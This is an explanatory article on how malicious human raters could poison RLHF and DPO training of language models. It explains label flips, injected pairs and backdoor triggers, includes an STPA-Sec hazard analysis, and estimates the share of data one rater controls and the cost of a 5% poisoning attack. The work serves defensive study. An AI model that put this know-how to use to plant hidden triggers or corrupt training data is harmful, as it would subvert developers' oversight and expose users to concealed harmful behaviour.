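# Human labels and preference ratings as a channel for attacking model training

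## How do people's labels and preferences steer a model's training?

Data labelling means attaching judgements to examples so that a machine-learning model can learn to make the same judgements on new ones. It shapes much of the behaviour of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model first learns to predict text from a huge body of writing. People then give it examples of good answers, or compare answers it has produced, and further training moves the model towards the answers they favoured. A rater is anyone who supplies these labels or comparisons, including crowdworkers, contractors and ordinary users. Raters have some control over what the model learns, and a hostile rater can misuse it.

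The simplest training material is a labelled example, such as an email tagged "spam" or "not spam". During training, the model assigns a probability to each tag. A formula called the loss measures how far those probabilities are from the rater's tag, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss. The tag is the algorithm's only information about whether the email is really spam, so it adjusts the parameters to fit a wrong tag just as it would a right one.

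Tags of this kind suit questions with a correct answer, which a request for a bedtime story doesn't have. People can still say which of two stories is better, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that such relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert-written answers. Each judgement produces a preference pair: a prompt, two answers, and a label showing which answer the rater preferred.

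### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce the kind of answers that people rank highly when comparing them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn the text predictor GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The paper is old for the field but unusually clear about who did what. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters after a screening test.

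The work began with supervised fine-tuning. Raters wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. This produced the first version of the policy, the usual term for the language model under training when it is viewed as a rule for choosing answers.

Next, the policy produced four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, some from raters and others from OpenAI's customers, and a rater ranked the answers to each prompt. Each ranking gives a preference for every pair of answers, so one person in one sitting produces 6 preference pairs from four answers and 36 from nine.

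Even forty people working full time cannot judge every answer that a model produces during training. So Ouyang and colleagues trained a stand-in, the reward model. They took a fine-tuned language model, removed its last layer, and made it output a single number for any prompt and answer: the score. To connect scores with comparisons, they relied on an assumption that Rafailov and colleagues spell out as the Bradley-Terry model. If answer $A$ has score $r(A)$ and answer $B$ has score $r(B)$, the probability that a rater prefers $A$ is

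$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores mean 50%, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training looks for scores that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, and it does so by reducing this loss on each pair, where $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred and $y_l$ the other one:

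$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big).$$

Suppose the reward model scores the better of two answers 1 point above the worse. If the label also favors the better answer, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31. Reversing the label without changing either text raises the loss to $-\log 0.27$, or 1.31. The increase always equals the score gap, so at a gap of 3 the loss would rise from 0.05 to 3.05. A reversed label therefore raises the loss most where the reward model most strongly favored the better answer, and training on it narrows the gap that earlier accurate labels had created.

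The formula does not record why a label differs from the prediction. This is partly deliberate, since honest people often disagree. OpenAI's training raters agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. At Anthropic the figure was about 63%, according to Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A method that treats preference as a probability can accommodate this much disagreement, but it will also accept a dishonest label as another instance of the less likely outcome.

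In the last stage the policy practises against the reward model. It receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. The quantity that PPO tries to raise is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

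which is the average score minus a penalty. The penalty measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the policy as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, and the parameter $\beta$ sets its strength. The penalty is there because the reward model is only reliable on text similar to what it saw in training. A policy that wanders too far can find odd answers that score well and that no rater would like.

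Human feedback on a few tens of thousands of prompts can matter more than a hundredfold difference in model size. On OpenAI's own test prompts, raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Human demonstrations and comparisons both contributed to that result, so it can't be attributed to comparisons alone.

### Training on the pairs directly

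Fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is laborious and often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimization (DPO) skips both steps by training the policy directly on the preference pairs. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likens DPO to ordinary supervised learning.

DPO rests on a piece of algebra. For any given reward, the policy that does best on the penalised objective above has a known form:

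$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

In words: start from the reference model's probability for the answer, multiply it by an amount that grows with the score, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute in practice. But one can solve the equation for the reward, which gives

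$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

and the troublesome term depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share it, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between their scores, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains the policy and no separate reward model:

$$\text{loss}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

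The policy's probabilities, relative to the reference model's, now replace the scores. An implied gap of 1 still means a 73% predicted preference, and the losses are still 0.31 and 1.31.

As in the PPO objective, beta sets how far the policy may move from the reference model in response to a given preference, and a smaller beta lets the same pairs move it much further. For a score gap of 1, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds between the two answers by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, that is a factor of 2.7. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is about 22,000, which is only about 5% per token (a word or piece of a word) when spread over 200 tokens.

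In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did as well as PPO or better at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding short dialogues. For an attacker, the main difference is that a corrupted pair affects the policy directly, without first changing a reward model. DPO also gives extra weight to pairs that the current policy orders wrongly. This is useful with honest data because the policy can learn most from those pairs, but reversed pairs will often get the extra weight too.

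### Why one comparison reaches answers that nobody rated

A reward model uses the same parameters to score every answer. Suppose a rater compares two answers about a medicine's side effects and prefers the one that expresses uncertainty. Training raises that answer's score relative to the other's by adjusting parameters that respond to features of the text, perhaps the cautious wording, the length or the mention of a drug. The score of any other answer with those features then changes a little too, whatever its prompt.

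One pair alone doesn't show which feature explains the rater's preference, but many pairs that share a feature do. A consistent pattern in a rater's labels therefore influences training more than the same number of scattered errors.

PPO then applies what the reward model has learned to text that no rater has read. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts without human labels at this stage. The policy wrote new answers to them, and the reward model scored each one. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, consider this ability to extend safe behaviour from a few human judgements to be RLHF's main advantage, and they show that an attacker can exploit it. They also point out that raters can neither choose nor label the policy's answers during PPO, so a malicious rater can influence this stage only through the reward model. DPO has no separate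 reward model, but the effects of its training labels also spread to other prompts, because the policy uses the same parameters for all of them.

OpenAI's InstructGPT project gives some evidence of how well models generalize from human feedback. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of raters they hadn't been trained on with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for raters in their training data. So they had mostly learned preferences that the raters shared, and only a little that was peculiar to individuals. The evidence for transfer between topics is more anecdotal. InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages, even though over 96% of the training data was in English.

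### Where human judgement enters training in 2026

People score a smaller share of the answers than they did in 2022. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes RLHF from two newer sources of reward. In mathematics and programming, a program can check an answer against a known solution or a set of tests without a rater, though somebody still has to decide what else to reward, such as style or length, and by how much. For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. A language model acting as an AI rater judges the answer on each criterion, and the judgements combine into a score. This score depends heavily on the quality of the AI rater.

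According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the company uses simple rules and test cases to supply the reward wherever answers are easy to check. For everything else, it has replaced the conventional reward model, which needs many human comparisons, with a "generative" one that uses a rubric to reason about an answer. The same network serves as both policy and judge, and reinforcement learning improves it in both roles.

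Even this method uses human labels, though DeepSeek reports that it needs "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". A small set helps the defender because it takes less work to inspect. But each label in it presumably has more influence, and a policy that also acts as the judge could pass an error on to itself.

Anthropic still uses raters to compare responses. It states in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, and in the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, that it engages crowdworkers through data-work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Its post-training also aims at the values in Claude's constitution, a written document, so raters' choices are one influence among several, and it is hard to tell from outside how much they matter. Ordinary users may be raters too. Lodoen and Orchard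 reproduce a ChatGPT screen that prompts a user to pick the better of two responses, and they presume that OpenAI uses the choice to train a later reward model.

Training with AI raters still depends on human labels, but at an earlier stage. By 2023, according to Rafailov and colleagues, developers were already using models tuned on human feedback to generate more preference data about harmlessness, with a written rubric as the only new human contribution. Whatever the original human raters taught those models could then affect the synthetic labels.

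*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write a separate rubric for each research question. The main training signal is human preferences between reports, supplemented by format checks and AI quality scores. With preference-based rewards alone, the rubrics picked the report that people had preferred about 65% of the time. This agreement is far from perfect but high enough for the human comparisons to matter. A corrupted comparison could change how the model writes rubrics, and those rubrics may then grade far more reports than people ever compared.

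### The vocabulary of attacks

Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change what a model learns. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, distinguish two forms that recur throughout the research. A label flip reverses the label on an existing example or preference pair and leaves its text unchanged. In the simplified DPO models they analyse, each flip shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount. An injection adds new examples or pairs that the attacker wrote.

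A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training. It appears only when the prompt contains a certain word or pattern, called the trigger, so the model behaves normally in tests without the trigger.

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has changed or added. Researchers usually report it as a percentage of the whole dataset. If InstructGPT's forty or so contractors had divided the comparisons equally, each would have supplied, and could have poisoned, about 2.5% of them.

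## What does a hazard analysis show when raters are treated as controllers?

A contractor who supplies 2.5% of the comparisons used to train a chatbot has no authority over the product but still influences its behavior. Safety engineers deal with this kind of divided control in airliners and power plants, and one of their methods, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), applies fairly well to raters. STPA is a hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm.

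Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, stress that accidents can happen even when no component has failed. In one of their examples, from the Washington state car ferries, a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off, as every car on a ferry does. The devices disabled the rental cars, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. Both the devices and the ferries had worked as designed. A training algorithm also works as designed when it fits a false label.

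### From losses to scenarios

STPA begins with losses, which are outcomes that any stakeholder finds unacceptable, from a death to a leak of private data. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. At a nuclear plant, the release of radioactive material is a hazard, and the wind that carries it to a town is an outside condition. This distinction keeps the analysis on things that engineers can control. Negating a hazard gives a constraint, such as "the plant must not release radioactive material".

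Next the analyst draws the control structure, a map of who or what can direct whom. A controller sends control actions to a controlled process and receives feedback from it. Leveson and Thomas split the controller's decision-making into a process model, which is what the controller believes about the thing it controls, and a control algorithm, which is the rule that turns those beliefs into actions. In a person, these are a mental model and a way of deciding, shaped by training, procedures and experience. An arrow on the map means only that an instruction can travel that way, not that anyone will obey it.

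The third step looks for unsafe control actions, which lead to a hazard in a particular context. Braking, for example, is safe during landing but dangerous during take-off. According to Leveson and Thomas, a control action can be unsafe in four ways: the controller doesn't give it when it is needed; gives it when it does harm; gives it too early, too late or out of order; or stops it too soon or continues it too long. They regard this list as provably complete. The method assumes the worst case throughout, so an analyst may not exclude an unsafe action even if a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may fail.

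Finally, loss scenarios explain why a controller would take the unsafe action, or why a safe action might not take effect.

Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, extended the method to deliberate attacks under the name STPA-Sec. The handbook's version keeps most of the procedure, but when developing scenarios the analyst also asks whether an adversary could have introduced the flaw. An adversary might corrupt how a controller decides, or might forge, alter, block or read the control actions and feedback. Young and Leveson wanted analysts to spend less effort on the attacker and more on the structure that let the system become vulnerable. Leveson (2020), in *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, likewise argued that security should involve more than keeping intruders out. This broader view suits raters, because a malicious rater may be someone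 the company recruited, gave an account and paid for labels.

### The control structure of a labelling operation

The method gives roughly the structure below when applied to preference labelling. The details vary by company. For example, a company that hires its own raters needs no vendor.

| Controller and what it controls | Control action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Developer → data vendor | Contract, written guidelines, price, deadline | Delivered labels, summary quality figures |
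| Data vendor → quality team | Accuracy targets, rules for removing raters | Error rates, names of doubtful raters |
| Data vendor → rater | Account, tasks, pay | Finished work, questions about the guidelines |
| Quality team → rater | Gold questions, reviews, suspension | Answers, speed, agreement with other raters |
| Rater → dataset | Label on a preference pair | Confirmation and the next task |
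| Developer, using the dataset → reward model | Training run that fits scores to the labels | Accuracy on comparisons kept out of training |
| Reward model → policy | Score for each answer | The policy's new answers |
| Developer → policy | Release, retraining, withdrawal | Safety tests, user reports |

A gold question is a task with a known answer, mixed into a rater's work to test the rater. If the developer uses DPO, the two reward-model rows become one.

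In this table the dataset is a controlled process. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), which adapts STPA to AI, treats a hospital's patient data the same way. Calling the rater a controller is more debatable. The name RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, suggests that a label is feedback. Leveson and Thomas reserve "control" for decisions made in pursuit of a goal, usually with some authority or supervision, whereas someone can give feedback without knowing what it is for. By that standard, an honest rater who only reports a preference looks more like a sensor than a controller. A malicious rater uses labels to pursue a goal for the model, but still has no authority.

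Whether an analyst treats raters as controllers or as a source of feedback probably matters less than it seems. Leveson and Thomas point out that an analyst who classifies a control action as feedback will usually find the same problems later, when considering scenarios with wrong or missing feedback. Still, treating raters as controllers leads the analyst to ask early what a person could deliberately achieve with labels.

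Like any controller, a rater acts on a process model, which is an internal picture of the system being controlled. Raters form this picture from written guidelines, pay and test results, none of which contain information about the model being trained. The guidelines define a good answer, but raters learn from pay and test results what the job rewards, and the two can conflict. Raters who earn a fixed sum per task soon learn that they earn more by labeling quickly. If they pass every test, they have no reason to change their habits, even bad ones that the tests miss.

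### One loss worked through

One possible loss is that a deployed model gives harmful help, for instance by telling a user how to make a toxic gas. The matching hazard is that the released policy tends to comply with dangerous requests on at least some prompts. The user who asks is part of the environment, like the wind at the nuclear plant. The developer can't choose who will ask, but has some control over the policy. The first constraint is therefore that the released policy must refuse such requests. The second is that if it doesn't, the developer must notice and repair or withdraw it.

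A narrower hazard sits further upstream: the training data favors harmful answers over refusals. This one is within a rater's reach. Suppose that a prompt asks for dangerous help, that one answer refuses and the other complies, and that the guidelines call for the refusal. The rater's unsafe control actions then include these:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Route to the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | UCA-1: The rater skips the pair when the prompt asks for dangerous help | The data contains too few preferred refusals |
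| Given | UCA-2: The rater prefers the harmful answer when the prompt asks for dangerous help | Training makes the harmful answer more likely |
| Too early, too late or out of order | UCA-3: The rater corrects a wrong label after training on the data has begun | The model learns from the uncorrected label |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | UCA-4: The rater keeps applying old guidelines after the developer has tightened them | New labels teach the old, looser standard |

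UCA-4 departs slightly from the method. Leveson and Thomas use the duration category only for continuous actions such as braking, and a label is a single click. The category makes sense if the action is a rater's labelling over several weeks.

UCA-2 has the same effect on training as a label flip. It fits the handbook's subcategory for commands in the wrong direction, which is illustrated by uneven braking that turns an aircraft off course. A brake command acts at once and may cause an accident by itself, but a single label among tens of thousands barely changes the model, so UCA-2 makes most sense as a pattern across many of a rater's labels. The context can also be narrower, such as "when the prompt asks for dangerous help and contains a certain word", which would describe an attempt to plant a backdoor.

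UCA-2 could have at least three different causes. One is a careless rater, paid by the task, who reads only the first lines of each answer and picks the more detailed one. The guidelines asked for refusals, but this rater believes the job is to reward helpfulness. Leveson and Thomas would call this an inadequate process model, because the rater ignored or misread correct information.

A malicious rater has read the guidelines closely and prefers the harmful answer because it is harmful. The rater's process model may be accurate, but an adversary has put a flaw in the control algorithm. Such a rater may also have found out which tasks are gold questions and answer those correctly. Knowledge of the gold questions is an example of the leaks that analysts look for when using STPA-Sec.

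An outsider with a stolen account logs in as an honest rater and supplies the labels. Strictly speaking, the rater took no unsafe action. The handbook's control-path failures include this kind of case, where the controller sends nothing but the system responds as if it had. The forged labels also benefit from the account owner's good record.

A careless rater, a thief using a stolen account, and a malicious rater can all leave the same entry in the dataset. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to describe an unsafe control action by the true situation and leave out the controller's beliefs. Intent therefore enters the analysis only in the scenarios, where the remedies also begin to differ. Clearer guidelines and a slower pace could help the careless rater, and better login security could keep out the thief. These measures do little about a malicious rater with a valid account. That rater can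 ignore the constraint "raters must not prefer harmful answers", so the developer needs a safeguard that works without the rater's cooperation.

### Missing feedback in both directions

Drawing a control structure can make a flaw obvious before the later steps begin. A typical flaw is a controller that lacks the feedback needed to choose well. The handbook gives the example of a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals kept breaking, though the same pedals held up in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it stops, but the simulator's software left this out, so pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. The best solution was to give pilots the missing feedback, since punishing them or buying stronger pedals would not have addressed the cause.

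Raters get even less feedback. A label's effect appears weeks or months later, if at all, in a model the rater may never knowingly use, and it is mixed with the effects of everyone else's labels. An honest rater who misunderstands one rule can repeat the mistake through an entire project. Gold questions help only if they happen to test that rule.

Developers also get little feedback from raters. A label records which answer the rater chose, but not why. The reasons matter because honest raters disagree so often that an unusual choice is weak evidence of error or malice. A vendor between the raters and the developer may pass on even less, such as a few summary figures. Asking raters to explain their choices in writing would probably expose a good deal of carelessness, but a malicious rater can invent a plausible reason.

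Rismani and colleagues found a related gap when they studied image generators. Model developers often used datasets that other people had collected and processed at a different time, with no feedback loop between the two groups. The data scientists also gave no feedback to the responsible-AI analyst whose safety requirements they were supposed to meet. To the researchers, this suggested that nobody was controlling the quality of the training data, and they proposed a formal approval step.

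The missing feedback may hinder honest raters more than hostile ones. An attacker who expects certain labels to produce certain behaviour can test for that behaviour once the model is publicly released. An honest rater has no particular reason to run that test and wouldn't know what to look for.

### Published analyses and where they draw the line

Several groups have applied STPA or STPA-Sec to machine learning, but none of the analyses below appears to model an individual rater who intends to corrupt the model. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) noted that most earlier studies covered only operation after deployment, which leaves out training. It proposed DeepSTPA, which draws control loops for each stage at which a machine-learning project handles data. A rater could appear in such a loop.

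Work on security has the same tendency. In *SAM*, Hallajiyan, Dharmalingam and colleagues applied STPA-Sec to an app that recommends insulin doses and to software that measures bone density from scans. They asked how an attacker could feed these products false inputs through a connected device such as a glucose meter. They assumed that the model ran in a secure environment and left attacks on its training out of scope.

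The most informative test so far is a wargame from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, described in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026). It set a team of defenders against a team of attackers in a scenario where a swarm of surveillance drones guards a base. The defenders used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose countermeasures. The attackers used a modified version and knew only part of the design. Both teams listed the same four losses, but the defenders overlooked the hazard that a drone might become uncontrollable.

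The attackers came up with 21 attacks. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of them, and 10 succeeded at least in part. One successful attack exploited a feature that was working properly. The drones automatically investigate ambiguous signals, so the attackers created some to lure a drone away from the real threat.

Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate attacks, and the result of 10 out of 21 gives some support for that. But a team using the method still missed about half of what another team found by thinking in much the same way. This was a single exercise, and no third team worked from an ordinary checklist, so we can't tell whether STPA-Sec did better than the alternatives. Walsh and colleagues list the poisoning of training data among the new dangers of AI, but their control diagram covers the swarm in operation, from the human operator down to the sensors,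 and doesn't include training or raters.

Analyses of the development process come closer. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applied STPA and an older method, which lists the ways each component can fail, to the making of text-to-image systems. It also drew on expert interviews and workshops with artists. Rismani and colleagues later studied a sepsis alarm for premature babies, an automatic insulin system and image generators used for storyboards. Their analysis covers decisions about data sources and labelling, and in the sepsis case its controllers include the teams that collect and process the data. But the unsafe actions they describe there are mistakes, such as choosing the wrong clinical variables, not sabotage.

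A safety measure can create a new labelling channel. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used a language model to help analyse a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. One hazard was that the app might not adapt to its users' tastes, and a suggested remedy was to collect users' feedback on the recommendations and use it to improve them. That would make every user a rater. When Hong and colleagues then looked for unsafe control actions, their worked example was data scientists changing the model or its instructions, and they did not mention hostile user feedback.

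### Compared with a list of known attacks

Security teams don't need STPA to learn that raters might be hostile, because they could find this risk in an existing catalogue. *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) lists 78 risks. One entry covers attacks on data annotation, and another describes a hypothetical "malicious supervisor" who counts every tank in a satellite photo as two.

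A control structure is more useful for analysing the circumstances around the attack. McGraw and colleagues list countermeasures for many of their risks, but those for datasets concern the similarity of training and test data and would not catch the tank counter. An analyst working from the table of control actions has to ask who could notice the false count, what information that person receives, and whether it arrives before training. The analyst can also use the table to identify skipped pairs, late corrections and outdated guidelines. A catalogue of attacks could omit these because they need no attacker, though an attacker could use any of them.

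The catalogue's own advantage is the technical knowledge it contains. For example, McGraw and colleagues mention that someone who manipulates a dataset may be able to set up special trigger conditions. The four types of unsafe control action would not lead an analyst to think of a secret trigger if they had never heard of one. Hallajiyan and colleagues addressed this by combining STPA-Sec with a database of known vulnerabilities and published research on attacks. An analysis of raters would need similar sources.

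Security depends heavily on the scenarios, which are incomplete, even though the four types may be complete. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal procedure for building them, partly because newcomers may get stuck at that step and partly to make gaps easier to find. Rismani and colleagues add that the result depends on the analysts' values and on what they choose to include. They also think the language of control and feedback describes social influence poorly. This is a gap for raters, because the diagram has no obvious box for a group that shares the answers to gold questions or agrees on which labels to reverse.

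The sources disagree somewhat about how much time and money STPA takes. Leveson and Thomas, who wrote its standard guide, report that it takes much less of both than traditional hazard analysis. Hong and colleagues call it labor-intensive and poorly suited to fast software development. Both could be right, because most software teams do no hazard analysis at all, so even a less expensive method is an extra expense. Automation helps with the volume of work but less with judgement. For the hiking app, the language model helped to produce 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for under $2, but merging them under human supervision still left 50, and Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about ten.

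STPA also deliberately gives no probabilities. Calculating how likely an accident is requires assuming that failures occur at random with a stable frequency, and Leveson and Thomas argue that people and software don't behave that way. Their argument is especially strong for a malicious rater, who chooses when to give a false label and can change tactics after a new check appears. But a developer with a limited budget still has to decide whether malicious raters deserve more attention than, say, stolen model files. STPA lets the developer rank these dangers by the severity of the loss, but not by its likelihood.

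A control diagram also cannot show how much a given number of false labels would change a model. McGraw and colleagues advise engineers to consider what fraction of the training data an attacker could control. The labelling table helps engineers estimate that fraction because it identifies who controls each share of the data, which might be a few percent for one rater and all of it for a vendor. Only experiments or mathematical analysis of the training can show whether a few percent is enough for an attack, because that depends on how the model learns.

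## Who can reach this channel, and has it been abused?

Contractors, freelancers, volunteers and ordinary users can all put judgements into a model's training data. An attacker among them would care about how much of each example one person can write and what share of the examples one person can supply.

### What each group can change

Some raters only choose the better of two answers. They write neither the prompt nor the answers, so a hostile rater in this role can reverse labels but can't add text. The rater could still reverse labels selectively, for example by voting against every answer that criticises a certain company. Planting a backdoor is harder, because the trigger has to appear in the prompts. The rater must either hope that someone else supplies the trigger or choose a word that people already use, in which case ordinary users may set off the hidden behaviour by accident.

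Many raters also write prompts. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected preferences from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and from freelancers on a similar site called Upwork. Each worker chatted with a model that offered two responses at every turn and chose one of them, so the same person controlled both the prompt and the label.

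Rando and Tramèr's backdoor attack relies on the same person writing the prompt and judging the answers. The attacker writes a harmful request, adds a secret word and prefers the more harmful answer. They point out that a developer could instead have one rater write the prompt and another judge the answers. Anthropic hadn't explored this, since one person per conversation already gave good results. More recent projects also ask contractors for prompts. In a first-person account that The Spinoff published in October 2025, a contractor's first assignment was to find public-domain images and think up questions that would make a chatbot reason about them.

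A smaller group can also write answers. Late in Anthropic's project, Upwork freelancers could edit one of the model's responses, and Anthropic recorded the edited version as better than the original. These edits affected less than 10% of the data from that phase. An attacker who can edit responses can insert a bad answer instead of waiting for the model to produce a suitable one.

Volunteers on public datasets may have all three powers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a project in which more than 13,500 people wrote prompts, replied as the assistant and ranked one another's replies. The project limited each person's control by splitting conversations into small tasks and combining several people's rankings. It automatically removed messages that several users had marked as spam, and moderators used a "Trollboard" of the users with the most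 complaints and down-votes to decide whose work to check. An attacker who got past these safeguards could reach every developer who later downloaded the data, without working for any of them.

Large AI companies often use data vendors to recruit and manage contract raters. Casilli, in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes a newspaper report that thousands of people rate and moderate Google's AI output through GlobalLogic, a Hitachi company. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports, citing an internal document, that OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Some of these contractors review others' work, and a hostile reviewer could let false labels through or get honest raters dismissed.

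Vendor staff above the reviewers may have much wider access and be able to alter a whole delivery of labels at once. They could also misstate the guidelines to honest raters, who would then supply the false labels for them.

Other raters work for the developer. One journalist in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* spent months looking for entry-level media work before joining xAI as a trainer for its chatbot, Grok.

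Someone who buys or borrows a rater's account can do anything the rater could do with it. One person may also control several accounts. Five accounts held by one person look like five modest contributors, so a developer who measures each account's share of the data will underestimate that person's share.

Chatbot users write their own prompts and can rate the answers, usually with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but the company decides whether to train on those ratings. Each user normally contributes a tiny share of the ratings, but nobody recruits or screens users, and one person may be able to operate many accounts. Rando and Tramèr warn that preference data, already hard to check, could become harder to check if developers automatically add feedback from millions of untrusted users. Researchers have since tested attacks of this kind, which a later section covers.

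### How much of a dataset one person can hold

Early in their project, Bai and colleagues identified their most prolific workers, about 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data. They averaged about 4% each, and the busiest probably supplied a good deal more, since output in this kind of work tends to be very uneven.

This count comes from when Anthropic was choosing which workers to keep, so the shares in the finished dataset may differ. But the pattern was similar later, when Anthropic gave its regular tasks to about 30 selected workers, half from Mechanical Turk and half from Upwork. The Mechanical Turk workers usually produced 80–85% of the group's comparisons in a given week, or 5–6% each on average. The Upwork freelancers averaged a little over 1%.

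The finished dataset had about 162,000 comparisons, so 1% is 1,620 and 5% is 8,100. An average member of the early top 20, at 4%, would have supplied about 6,500. A single hard-working rater could therefore easily have controlled 1% of a leading company's preference data in 2022, and the busiest could have controlled 5%.

Rando and Tramèr had to poison about 5% of their training data before the backdoor survived in the finished chatbot, and they thought such a share "might be impractical in real scenarios". Bai and colleagues' figures suggest it is more practical than that. But Rando and Tramèr poisoned only the harmlessness comparisons, where workers try to provoke a model into bad behaviour, and more people shared that work. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic used 324 workers to collect 38,961 of these hostile conversations,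 and that about 50 of the workers produced about 80% of them. Those 50 workers produced an average of 1.6% each, so three or four typical members of the group would have had to cooperate to reach 5%.

One person could also, in theory, have poisoned 5% of the data alone. The harmlessness set that Rando and Tramèr poisoned had about 42,000 comparisons, so 5% is 2,100 comparisons, or 525 conversations at about four comparisons each. Ganguli and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations and found that they could finish at least ten conversations an hour. At that pace, the attack would take about 53 hours, and Anthropic would have paid the attacker between $800 and $1,000. This estimate assumes that enough tasks were available and that nobody noticed anything odd.

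Some newer public datasets spread the work more widely. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, in which 227 raters judged 10,461 pairs, with four judgements per pair, or about 184 judgements per person. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces another dataset with 3,603 raters, who made a median of 67 comparisons each. The table compares the average shares, assuming an equal split for InstructGPT and the last three datasets.

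| Dataset | Raters counted | Average share per rater |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic preference data, early count (Bai and colleagues) | About 20 most prolific | 4% |
| OpenAI's InstructGPT comparisons | About 40 | 2.5% |
| Anthropic hostile conversations (Ganguli and colleagues) | About 50 most prolific | 1.6% |
| MultiPref (*ResponseRank*) | 227 | 0.4% |
| Community Alignment (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*) | 3,603 | 0.03% |
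| OpenAssistant (Kilcher and colleagues) | Over 13,500 | Under 0.01% |

The last row is the least reliable guide to what one person could do, because it is an average and Kilcher and colleagues report that a small number of "power users" contributed a significant proportion of OpenAssistant.

If ten thousand contractors split the labels equally, each would likewise supply only 0.01%. But vendors divide contractors into projects and teams. The contractor in The Spinoff joined a group of about 30 people, where an equal share of the work would be around 3%. If that group produces all of the developer's data on some subject, each member supplies around 3% of that data, however many people work on other subjects. AI companies don't normally publish how labels are divided among raters, so outsiders can't tell what share the busiest rater for a current commercial model supplies.

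### Why someone might misuse the access

Money is the best-documented motive, and it mostly leads to careless work. Ganguli and colleagues found that some crowdworkers reused a template, repeatedly asking for an insulting term that started with a given letter and described some group. This filled the dataset with near-copies that taught Anthropic little about its model, but the workers presumably just wanted to finish their tasks.

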